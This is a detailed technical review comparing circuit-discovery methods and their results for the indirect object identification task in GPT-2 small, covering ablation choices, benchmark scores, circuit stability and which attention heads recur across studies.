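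### Learning which edges to keep

EAP and exact patching both score each edge while the others are intact. They can therefore miss heads whose role other heads can fill, and they don't measure the effect of removing thousands of edges together. Mask-learning methods, such as Li and Janson's Uniform Gradient Sampling, instead optimise the whole circuit. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over components, and Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning (2024) learns one over edges.

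Two slower methods found more faithful circuits than EAP in one benchmark. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists results for all three methods on its page *Circuit Discovery on IOI 200 examples v1*, after each had cut about 96.6% of the edges. Edge Pruning had a KL divergence of 0.25, ACDC 0.92 and EAP 3.47. EAP took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours.

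A second comparison that counts heads, Wizwand's *Circuit Discovery on IOI (Sparsity, KL, Logit Diff, Attention Heads)* from December 2025, gives these figures. "EP" is presumably Edge Pruning, and sparsity is the share of the model that the method removed.

| Method | Sparsity | Heads kept | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 96.74% | 116 | 2.447 | −0.181 |
| EP | 96.16% | 41 | 0.36 | 3.21 |
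| Multi-Granular Node Pruning | 96.74% | 21 | 0.6 | 3.203 |

A circuit with few edges can still include most of the model's heads if one edge is enough to include a head. EAP kept 116 of the 144 heads, more than four times as many as Wang and colleagues listed, yet its circuit scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. EAP ranks edges individually, without concentrating them on a few heads. Uniform Gradient Sampling penalizes edges scattered across many heads, so head counts from the two methods are not directly comparable.

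The other two methods found circuits with almost the same logit difference, one with 41 heads and the other with 21. The 41-head circuit had a lower KL divergence, so its additional heads may help to reproduce other parts of the output. Logit difference compares only the two names, so it gives no reason to prefer either circuit.

### A search without ablation

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) find heads without ablating anything. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few features at a time, and look for heads whose features differ between IOI prompts and prompts without a repeated name.

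1. Run GPT-2 small on 250 IOI prompts and 250 corrupted prompts in which a third name replaces the second mention of the subject. Average each head's output over all positions.
2. Train the autoencoder on ten of these prompts, with 200 features available.
3. For each head and prompt, record the most active feature as the head's code.
4. Let $P$ be the set of codes a head produces on IOI prompts and $N$ the set on corrupted ones. Score the head by $|P\setminus N|/|P\cup N|$, the share of its codes that occur only on IOI prompts.
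5. Rescale the scores with a softmax over the heads, and keep those above a threshold.

For example, a head might have codes 3, 17 and 42 on IOI prompts and codes 3 and 60 on corrupted prompts. Two of its four distinct codes, 17 and 42, occur only on IOI prompts, so its score is 0.5.

The resulting circuit has 40 heads. O'Neill and Bui tested it by replacing all other heads' outputs with their values on prompts where the subject's name had been swapped.

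| Heads left intact | Number of heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| All | 144 | 3.55 |
| Published circuit | 26 | 4.11 |
| Sparse-autoencoder circuit | 40 | 3.62 |
| Random heads from outside that circuit | 40 | −2.23 |
| None | 0 | −3.55 |

The researchers describe their circuit as slightly worse than the published one because its logit difference is lower. But it is more faithful, because its logit difference differs from the full model's by 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the published circuit.

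The 40 heads include both negative heads and head 2.2, one of the two previous token heads. O'Neill and Bui present this as an advantage over ACDC, which needed a very low threshold to find these two classes. The published circuit has only 26 heads, so at least 14 of the 40 lie outside it.

The method tests whether a head's output distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, not whether the model uses that output. Among the previous token heads, for example, the autoencoder picked out 2.2, although removing 4.11 had about seven times as much effect in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' experiment. Some of the additional heads could respond to the repeated name without affecting the answer. The whole circuit's good score does not rule this out, because a faithful circuit can still contain heads that do nothing.

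### One search with three replacement values

Most comparisons between searches change several things at once. *MIB* also contains a cleaner one, which runs EAP with mean, counterfactual and optimal ablation and keeps the rest of the search the same. The score is the *circuit-model distance*:

$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit the search finds when it is allowed to keep a share $k$ of the edges, and $f$ is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, measured from an empty circuit. A score of 0 means the circuits match the model at every size. The test always uses counterfactual ablation, whichever ablation the search used.

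The table gives IOI results for GPT-2 small and a newer model, Qwen-2.5 0.5B. The last column comes from a model that the benchmark's researchers trained to perform IOI with a known circuit, so they can calculate an AUC.

| Ablation used in the search | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) | Known circuit, AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
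| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| None (random circuits) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

In GPT-2 small, counterfactual ablation looks about ten times better than the other two ablations. *MIB* attributes this advantage partly to the test, which also uses counterfactual ablation. The last column supports this explanation, because counterfactual ablation does slightly worse than both alternatives when the right answer is known in advance. The size of the gap is also specific to GPT-2 small, since the three ablations are nearly equal in Qwen-2.5.

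The result for optimal ablation is weak evidence about Li and Janson's own method, because they trained the constants together with the choice of edges. To save computation, the benchmark's researchers trained the constants first and then ran EAP with them. With counterfactual ablation, Uniform Gradient Sampling, EAP and EAP-IG all scored 0.03, and exact patching of every edge scored 0.02. EAP-IG had no measurable advantage over EAP in GPT-2 small, although in Qwen-2.5 it reduced the distance from 0.15 to 0.02 or less.

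These low scores mostly reflect performance on large circuits, because the integral gives equal weight to every size from no edges to all of them. Circuits with fewer than 3% of the edges make up only 3% of the range, so a search that failed completely on them and was perfect on larger ones would score about 0.03. In the ACDC paper, the published circuit has 1,041 edges, or 3.2% of the graph. EAP can therefore do well on this benchmark and still fail at the size of the published circuit, as it did in the comparison where its 116 heads gave the wrong name a higher score.

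*MIB* has a second score, the *circuit performance ratio*, which integrates $f$ itself, so circuits score higher if they outperform the full model. Searches that leave out negative heads do better on this score, while searches that include them when they have a strong effect do better on CMD. *MIB* treats both goals as legitimate. Someone who only wants to know what helps the model choose "Mary" can leave out 10.7 and 11.10, but a full account of its behaviour has to include them.

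### Why overlap with the published list is circular

The AUC scores for IOI measure how closely a search's results match the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found using ABC prompts, logit difference and a particular sequence of tests. A search with other settings may correctly identify a different set of important components and score lower as a result.

Conmy and colleagues' results show how much the scores depend on the answer key. Besides IOI, they tested ACDC on two compiled models. X-Proportion calculates the share of letters that are "x", and the other model reverses a list. The answer keys for both compiled models assume zero ablation. All the scores below are for edges and use each task's own metric.

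| Task | Basis of the answer key | ACDC with corrupted activations | ACDC with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | ABC prompts | 0.589 | 0.447 |
| Share of "x" | Zero ablation | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| List reversal | Zero ablation | 0.200 | 1.000 |

On all three tasks, ACDC scores higher with the ablation that matches the key. Judging by IOI alone, zero ablation would seem the worse choice for circuit discovery, but it scores higher on the other two tasks. Three tasks are too few to prove that the match is the only cause, but Miller and colleagues later found that correcting the key for the "x" task removed the apparent errors there.

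The edge scores for IOI also rely on a reference list in which many edges were never verified individually. The 2022 study mainly described connections between classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues built the list by connecting every head in one class to every head in any class it feeds, and adding all connections between these heads and the MLP blocks. With only the resulting 1,041 edges intact, the model's logit difference on their prompts fell from 4.11 to 3.24, and the KL divergence was 0.44. In the Wizwand comparisons, Edge Pruning found circuits of similar size with divergences of 0.25 and 0.36. The figures are only roughly comparable because the prompts may differ, but they suggest that a search could score lower for finding a more faithful circuit than the reference.

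The published list can also influence a search method before anyone compares the results with the list. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence partly because it recovered circuits that other researchers had already found. O'Neill and Bui chose the threshold for their 40-head circuit by maximising its F1 score, which rises as the circuit includes more of the published heads and fewer others. A circuit chosen this way agrees with the 26 heads partly because of how it was chosen, so the agreement provides little new evidence for them. *MIB* does not score searches in GPT-2 small by overlap with the list, but in separate experiments on what information components carry, its IOI baselines examine only the heads that Wang and colleagues identified.

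Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by people are imperfect, which adds noise when automated searches are compared with them, and that overlap with a known circuit can't be used for a task nobody has studied yet. But in the course notes by Atkinson and Prakash, Atkinson considers testing automated searches against known circuits a more important contribution than the ACDC algorithm itself, and thinks the idea has held up reasonably well. The test is fair if the search uses the same ablation, metric and prompts as were used to find the known circuit. Researchers can then check, for example, whether a fast approximation finds the same edges as a slow exact method.

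When lists of heads come from different settings, agreement between them is more informative than disagreement. A head that appears under several ablations and metrics probably matters for the task, provided nobody chose the settings to produce that result. But when ACDC returns 9.2 or 11.11, the overlap doesn't show whether the search made a mistake or Wang and colleagues missed a head. They probably did miss heads 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues added to the published circuit, yet an overlap score would count all three as false positives.

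## Do repeated searches return the same circuit?

When ACDC returns a head that Wang and colleagues did not list, the cause may be the ablation, the metric or an accident of the search. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know how much two circuits differ when the ablation and metric stay the same. The usual measure is the overlap between their sets of edges,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

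Two circuits of 1,000 edges each that share 500 have an overlap of 33%, because together they contain 1,500 different edges. Two random circuits of that size in GPT-2 small would share about 31 edges, an overlap of 1.6%.

### Reordering the heads and changing the names

ACDC tests edges one at a time, so its result can depend on the order in which it tests them. That order is arbitrary within a layer, because the heads work in parallel and their numbering has no meaning. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) reran ACDC on IOI with the heads in each layer in different orders. They kept the threshold at 0.00398, the value at which Conmy and colleagues had found both negative heads. Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the indirect object a higher probability than the subject.

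| | Counterfactual ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 353 | 2,195 |
| Edges found in every run | 174 | 302 |
| Edges found in at least one run | 608 | 6,951 |
| Average accuracy | 90.75% | 87.50% |

About half of a typical circuit appears in every run under counterfactual ablation, compared with about one seventh under zero ablation, so the choice of ablation affects how repeatable the search is as well as what it finds. The threshold may explain part of the difference, because the same value keeps six times as many edges under zero ablation, and many of these may be weak edges that survive only in some search orders.

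EAP has no order to vary and makes no random choices, but it still selected different edges when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, a change that should not affect the task. The overlap fell as they kept more of the top-ranked edges, so the ranking is most stable at the top. Two EAP circuits may therefore differ in their lower-ranked edges just because the prompts used different names.

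Searches that learn a mask start from random values and add random noise during training, so their results can vary between runs. Edge Pruning gave fairly repeatable circuits when it minimised KL divergence, with an overlap of 34% between the least similar pair. With a loss based only on the task's answer, the lowest overlap was 6.4%, although average accuracy was slightly higher (98.65% compared with 96.95%). Chen and colleagues attribute the greater agreement under KL divergence to its covering the whole vocabulary. Fewer circuits can reproduce the model's output across the whole vocabulary than can reproduce only the answer.

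### Searching for a second circuit on purpose

Most of Chen and colleagues' evidence comes from DiscoGP, another method that learns which edges to keep. It sets all other edges to zero, so the circuit has to work on its own. Two runs on IOI from different random starting points each gave a circuit with 100% accuracy, but their edges overlapped by only 18.5%.

The researchers then penalised the search for reusing edges. The search already favoured small circuits that perform the task and whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. If $R$ is the set of edges in earlier circuits and $p_e$ is the search's current score for keeping edge $e$, the added penalty is

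$$\frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}p_e,$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the search found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both with 100% accuracy, that shared only 96 edges. That is an overlap of 4.1%, compared with about 1.9% for random circuits of the same sizes. Across 20 penalised runs, average accuracy was 99.59%, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

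Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small has many circuits for IOI and that these circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backups that take over after damage. They also reject the weaker idea that the circuits share an indispensable core.

Their results show that a small circuit with perfect accuracy need not be the only one. But accuracy depends only on whether the correct name gets the higher logit. A circuit scores 100% whether it puts "Mary" ahead by 0.1 or by 10 on every prompt. Two circuits with the same accuracy may therefore differ greatly in how well they match the model's logit difference of about 3.5.

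Removing one circuit from the model also casts doubt on whether the two are independent. The first circuit, A, shares only 96 of the 1,289 edges in the second, B, so removing A leaves 1,193 of B's edges in place. Yet the remaining model scored 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Either the shared edges are essential to B, or active edges outside both circuits interfere with it.

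### A circuit with three edges

The small set of shared edges turns out to do a lot. Chen and colleagues report that the 11 common edges scored over 90% by themselves. By testing smaller subsets, they found three edges that scored 86.7%:

1. From the input to the first MLP block.
2. From the first MLP block to the value input of head 10.7.
3. From head 10.7 to the output.

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the score of the right answer. Here it probably favors the right answer because zero ablation has removed everything from its query and key inputs. Those inputs are now the same at every position, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. It lowers the score of the names it attends to, and "John" occurs twice while "Mary" occurs once, so it should lower "John" more. If this is right, the three edges solve IOI by counting names, without any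 of the steps that Wang and colleagues described.

In a normal run, head 10.7 instead mostly suppresses the name that the name movers have copied. A search under zero ablation can therefore find parts of the model that do the task differently from the intact model. Similarly, subnetwork probing succeeds in models with scrambled weights.

When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges, DiscoGP could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the usual mixture of the two name orders, ABBA and BABA. It did find accurate circuits when they searched each order separately, which they take as evidence that the core is dispensable. However, when the order is fixed, the answer is always in the same position (the first name in ABBA prompts), so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name repeats.

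They also cut the three edges from the otherwise intact model. Cutting any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. The second result is surprising for the two edges attached to head 10.7, since other studies found that removing this head raises the model's logit difference. Those studies did not use zero ablation, which might explain some of the conflict.

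### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits:

1. Assume that each edge makes a separate contribution to the output, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. A graph with $E$ edges contains $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of $s$ edges. For 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, this number has more than 1,900 digits.
3. Divide the possible effects into cells of width $\delta$. If no edge contributes more than $B$ to any of the $D$ coordinates, there are at most $(\lceil 2sB/\delta\rceil+1)^D$ cells.
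4. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits share a cell and have nearly the same effect. If the cells are crowded enough, one of them must contain two circuits with little overlap.
5. If the model's preferred token leads by a margin $\gamma$, changing every logit by less than $\gamma/2$ leaves the prediction the same.

The counting in steps 2 to 4 shows that two circuits can match each other, but not that either matches the full model. The proof separately assumes that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's. The first step is also doubtful for IOI, because the effects of name movers and their backups do not simply add up. The argument makes it plausible that a large graph contains multiple circuits, but does not establish that GPT-2 small has more than one for this task.

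### Searching on one template and testing on another

If the model handled each kind of sentence with its own circuit, a circuit found on one kind should work best on that kind. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this with EAP-IG. It used 600 prompts for each search, kept the top 5% of edges and tested the resulting circuits on 200 new prompts. Each score is the share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers, with an empty circuit as the zero point.

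| Circuit found on | Tested on ABBA | Tested on BABA | Tested on passive | Tested on three-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Three-person | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Passive prompts end with phrases such as "John was given a drink by". Three-person prompts name three people, two of whom give something to the third. GPT-2 small gets only 60.8% of the three-person prompts right, so a circuit has less behaviour to explain on them.

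The BABA circuit beats the passive circuit on passive prompts, 0.85 to 0.52, and beats the three-person circuit on three-person prompts. A simple explanation is that the templates share a mechanism, and the search selects its edges better when run on BABA prompts. The result is harder to explain if each template has a separate mechanism. The ABBA circuit recovers only 0.52 on BABA prompts, so it lacks something needed for these prompts. Ablating each edge directly, instead of estimating its effect, produced the same imbalance. The BABA circuit scored 0.93 on ABBA prompts, but the ABBA circuit scored only 0.54 on BABA prompts.

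The circuits' edges differed only slightly more between sentence forms than between samples of the same form. Circuits for ABBA, BABA and passive prompts overlapped by 57% on average. The researchers report a 58% overlap between circuits found on two halves of a set of prompts of the same kind, though they do not say which model or models this figure comes from. Circuits for prompts with names and prompts with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y" overlapped by only 30%, and neither transferred well to the other's prompts.

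A circuit that works on several templates could still combine separate mechanisms. An experiment demonstrated this by mixing IOI with a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence. The circuit found on IOI alone scored 0.24 on the sequence task, and the circuit found on the sequence task alone scored −0.47 on IOI. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.63 on both, and nearly all of its edges were in at least one of the separate circuits. The published list of 26 heads comes from a mixture of 15 templates, so we can't conclude from its good average score that all the templates use the same heads.

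### The same 26 heads on altered prompts

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports much greater stability. Its DoubleIO prompts repeat the indirect object as well as the subject, by adding a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink. Its TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time. The circuits found for both kinds of prompt contain all 26 published heads and no others.

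| Prompts | Edges in the new circuit | Full model's logit difference | Published circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 110 (published circuit) | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 120 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 130 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The ten extra edges for DoubleIO run from the second "Mary" to duplicate token heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 and previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11, two for each head. TripleIO needs another ten from the third "Mary".

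These edges explain why the published circuit outperformed the model. In that circuit only S2, the second "John", feeds the duplicate token and induction heads, so the test ablates the corresponding signal from the second "Mary". The circuit receives evidence that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, which reveals the answer. S-inhibition head 8.6, for example, attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model but much more to "John" in the circuit. Restoring the missing edges lowers the logit difference, but to below the model's.

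The complete agreement on heads is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nainani and colleagues started from the published circuit and only added edges, which could not remove a head. The edge overlaps of 92% and 85% likewise follow from adding 10 or 20 edges to the original 110. The researchers did recheck the circuit with path patching, and found no new name movers and the same four S-inhibition heads. The checks they describe also support the induction, duplicate token and previous token heads, for a total of 16. They give no comparable results for the eight backup heads or the two negative heads, so the evidence of reuse is weaker for those ten.

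Even a reused head may behave differently from prompt to prompt. On DoubleIO prompts, head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that this head helps determine which of the two repeated names the model suppresses.

### Different edges with the same effect

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* directly tests whether differences between edge lists matter. It studies copying in five Pythia models, where the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then other tokens, then "A B C", and has to predict "D". The researchers sorted the tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a mixed control. For each model, they ran ACDC on three fresh samples from each band and from the control, which gave 75 circuits.

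In Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, circuits from the same band overlapped by 58.9% on average and circuits from different bands by 55.7%. The difference is statistically reliable but much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Across the models, only 1–2% of the edges that seemed specific to one band appeared in all three of that band's samples.

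The researchers then took the edges common to all the bands and added those specific to one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own, whereas specialised edges should have helped mainly on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect separate mechanisms in small models that the researchers had trained to follow two different rules, so the method can find specialisation where it exists.

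The scoring method made a large difference. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9 but not the one from 8.6 to 10.0. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the edge to 9.9. *Source-level* evaluation restores everything 8.6 sends to later components, including the signal to 10.0, because the circuit contains at least one edge from that head. In the copying experiments, source-level evaluation raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

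Testing a list of heads resembles source-level evaluation because it leaves each listed head's connections to later components intact. The test can't distinguish two circuits that use the same heads but connect them differently, so a list of heads can look stable and faithful while the edges vary. Keeping the extra connections doesn't always raise the score. When Miller and colleagues tested the published IOI circuit, keeping only the listed edges gave a higher logit difference than keeping the heads with all their connections.

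### One mechanism or many circuits?

The results could mean that the model has one mechanism for IOI with many interchangeable connections, or that it has no single circuit, only many subsets that can each do the task. The disagreement is partly about what "circuit" means. In Wang and colleagues' toy case, two parallel chains can each complete the task. The chains are two circuits with no overlap if a circuit is a small set that can do the task, but they form one circuit if it has to be a complete account of how the task is done.

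A complete list of edges for IOI could be very long. Without the overlap penalty, Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits together contained 6,560 different edges, a fifth of the graph. The total was growing slowly by the last run, which added only 82 edges, but it probably includes many edges that the search kept by chance.

Two circuits can have low edge overlap and still use the same heads. If one circuit connects head 5.5 to the value input of 8.6 and another connects it to the key input, they share no edges but contain the same two heads. Low overlap between circuits found with different ablations is also weak evidence that the ablation matters, unless repeated runs with the same ablation overlap clearly more. For example, if circuits found under mean and counterfactual ablation overlapped by 50%, and repeating either search gave 55%, little of the difference could be attributed to the ablation.

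Head overlap measures membership more directly than edge overlap does, but longer lists overlap more by chance. Chen and colleagues' two circuits with 4.1% edge overlap shared 64.2% of the nodes that appeared in either circuit. But each circuit contained about 70% of the model's nodes, so random selections of the same size would have overlapped by about 54%. Two random lists of 26 heads would share only about five. All nine heads in Conmy and colleagues' main ACDC circuit are on the published list, which is therefore much better evidence of a common set than Chen and colleagues' 64.2%.

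Comparing the classes of heads in each circuit is the clearest way to tell the two interpretations apart. If the parts are interchangeable, repeated searches should find different heads doing the same jobs, such as 10.10 copying the name in place of 9.9. If the model has several mechanisms, some circuits should lack whole classes and work by other means. The three-edge circuit does lack whole classes, but it probably depends on conditions that zero ablation creates. The template results and Nainani and colleagues' path patching favour a shared mechanism, at least for the main steps. Heads in the same class can still work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits prompt by prompt in 2026 and found that a name mover can carry quite different internal signals on different templates while playing the same role.

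## Which heads appear in every list, and which only under particular choices?

No head appears in every list. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, come closest in tests of single heads, but small circuits and automated searches often omit them. Name movers tend to appear under different tests than S-inhibition heads do. Single-head tests of the intact model detect none of the eight backup heads.

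### Five tests, head by head

The table compares five tests from three studies. Zhang and Nanda restored heads after corrupting either S2 or both S1 and IO, using six combinations of corruption and metric in each case. Vaidvanathan and colleagues restored and removed heads using ABC prompts. Nainani and colleagues repeated path patching on prompts that mention the indirect object more than once.

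The first four tests use Zhang and Nanda's cut-off. A head is "found" if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads and has the same sign as in the 2022 study. When a test has six versions, a head needs to meet this standard in only one, and the table gives the number of versions in which it does. "Opposite" means that the effect has the wrong sign, and "borderline" means that it is too close to the cut-off to call. Path patching had no numerical cut-off, so "found" there means that the researchers' checks supported the head's role.

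| Head | Class | S2 corrupted, head restored | S1 and IO corrupted, head restored | ABC prompt, head restored | ABC prompt, head removed | Path patching on altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | Missed | Found, 5 of 6 | Found | Borderline, opposite | Found |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Found, 4 of 6 | Found, 6 of 6 | Found | Missed | Found |
| 10.0 | Name mover | Missed | Found, 5 of 6 | Found | Missed | Found |
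| 10.7 | Negative | Found, 6 of 6 | Found, 2 of 6 | Found | Found | Not tested |
| 11.10 | Negative | Found, 5 of 6 | Found, 2 of 6 | Found | Found | Not tested |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | Missed | Missed | Missed | Borderline | Found |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | Found, 6 of 6 | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | Found, 6 of 6 | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | Found, 4 of 6 | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
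| 5.5 | Induction | Found, 6 of 6 | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| 6.9 | Induction | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| 5.8 | Induction (fuzzy) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| 5.9 | Induction (fuzzy) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | Found, 2 of 6 | Missed | Missed | Borderline | Found |
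| 0.10 | Duplicate token (fuzzy) | Opposite, 2 of 6 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| 2.2 | Previous token | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| 4.11 | Previous token | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| 9.0 | Backup | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Not tested |
| 9.7 | Backup | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Not tested |
| 10.1 | Backup | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Not tested |
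| 10.2 | Backup | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Not tested |
| 10.6 | Backup | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Not tested |
| 10.10 | Backup | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Not tested |
| 11.2 | Backup | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Not tested |
| 11.9 | Backup | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Not tested |

The table's rows are the heads listed in the 2022 study, so that study has no column of its own. Optimal ablation has no column because Li and Janson did not publish results for individual heads. Automated searches return whole circuits instead of testing each head separately, so they need a separate comparison.

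Some of the single-head tests overlap, so a head that passes two of them may not have passed two independent tests. Corrupting S2 finds much the same heads as removal, and corrupting S1 and IO finds the same heads as restoration in an ABC run. Only 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 pass at least one test from each pair.

Heads 4.11 and 6.9 count as missed because they fall below the cut-off, even though removing either one lowers the logit difference by about 0.45, roughly an eighth of its normal value.

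### What the table says about each group

The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are the only heads that pass all four single-head tests, and their effect has the same direction in each. They may not be specific to IOI, since Zhang and Nanda also detected 10.7 as a harmful head on the Greater-Than task when they swapped the year and measured KL divergence.

All three name movers, the heads that write the answer, appear only when the corrupted prompt no longer contains the right name. None of them passes with the expected sign when removed alone, so a researcher who relied on removal would miss them.

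S-inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 and induction head 5.5 show the reverse pattern, passing when removed but not when restored in an ABC run. The fourth S-inhibition head, 7.3, has much weaker support than the other three, because it fails every restoration test and is borderline when removed. Duplicate token head 3.0 is similar, but it passes in two of the experiments that added noise at S2.

Seven other early heads (0.1, 0.10, 2.2, 4.11, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) never pass a single-head test with the expected sign. The evidence for them comes from path patching and from experiments on several heads at once. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the induction and duplicate token heads with their output on sentences where the position signal was altered. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads, but by less than 8% as much when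 they changed the repeated name and kept its position. The early heads therefore matter as a group because they provide position information. But the group includes 5.5 and 3.0, so the experiment does not show that each weaker member contributes.

The eight backup heads fail every test of one head at a time. Their place on the list depends on knocking out the name movers and on which heads already had a class. After the knockout, some S-inhibition heads also helped the right answer directly, but Wang and colleagues did not count them as backups because they were already on the list. The table has no column for Ahmad and colleagues' graded experiment because it measured how a head's contribution changes, and a head with a constant contribution could still belong to the circuit.

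### Necessary, sufficient or highly ranked

Researchers can mean three different things when they say that a head is in the circuit:

1. *Necessary when removed alone*: the intact model performs much worse without the head.
2. *Present in a sufficient circuit*: the head belongs to some set that performs the task when the researcher ablates everything else.
3. *Ranked near the top*: the head scores higher than most others on a chosen measure.

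None of these implies the others. The table gives four examples, using the 2022 study's naive circuit of 13 heads and the effects on the logit difference reported by Vaidvanathan and colleagues.

| Head | Effect of removing it alone | In the naive circuit? | Position when ranked by restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Falls by 0.29 | Yes | First |
| 8.6 | Falls by 1.21, the largest drop | Yes | 133rd of 144 |
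| 10.7 | Rises by 1.25 | No | Most harmful head |
| 2.2 | Falls by 0.06 | Yes | Effect close to zero |

The naive circuit matches the full model's average logit difference without either negative head, so a circuit can be sufficient without them even though they are consistently detected. The main ACDC circuit of Conmy and colleagues also omits both heads. Conversely, the naive circuit includes head 2.2, although removing that head from the intact model has almost no effect.

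When the standard of performance is low, membership of a sufficient circuit is weak evidence of a head's importance in the intact model. The three-edge circuit that Chen and colleagues found contains only one head, 10.7, and still ranks the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts. The circuit omits the name movers, but this does not show that they are irrelevant to the intact model.

### Six searches under one protocol

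In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, to compare six search algorithms on GPT-2 small. They kept the task and scoring the same for all six, with 256 IOI prompts for the search, 256 for evaluation, and logit difference as the metric. They used one random seed and a sparsity setting of 0.3. The searches selected whole heads and MLP blocks.

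Three of the algorithms, EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC, also appear in earlier studies of this circuit. The others work as follows:

- *EAP-GP* averages gradients as EAP-IG does, but follows a path shaped by the model's own gradients instead of a straight line between the corrupted and normal inputs.
- *IBCircuit* trains a mask over components, with a penalty that limits how much information they pass on.
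- *CD-T*, short for contextual decomposition, splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model.

IBCircuit and CD-T use only normal prompts, so even this comparison doesn't hold the corruption fixed for all six methods.

The researchers compared each algorithm's top 15 components with a reference list of 15 published heads. The patching score measures how much of the behaviour the circuit restores, and the ablation score measures how much remains when the researchers zero-ablate everything outside the circuit.

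| Algorithm | Reference heads in the top 15 | Patching score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.894 | 1.000 |

The three EAP methods agree with the published circuit far more than expected by chance, since fifteen components drawn at random would include one or two of the reference heads. Their selections concentrate on name movers and S-inhibition heads. Those two classes have only seven members, so each method must also have selected at least two reference heads from other classes. The reference heads they missed are probably mostly in early layers, since their selections are mainly in the middle and later layers.

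All three methods multiply a change in activation by a gradient, so their agreement doesn't count as three independent confirmations. Their results do show that name movers and S-inhibition heads can rank highly in the same search, but none of the four single-head tests ranked both classes highly as a whole.

ACDC scored low partly because of the reference list. Its top 15 heads included every head in layer 10, six of which are in the published circuit (10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.7 and 10.10). But only two of its 15 heads matched the reference list, so that list must omit at least four of these six. The list's description does not mention the circuit's two negative heads, and a list of 15 cannot include all of the other 24. Against all 26 heads, ACDC would score at least six.

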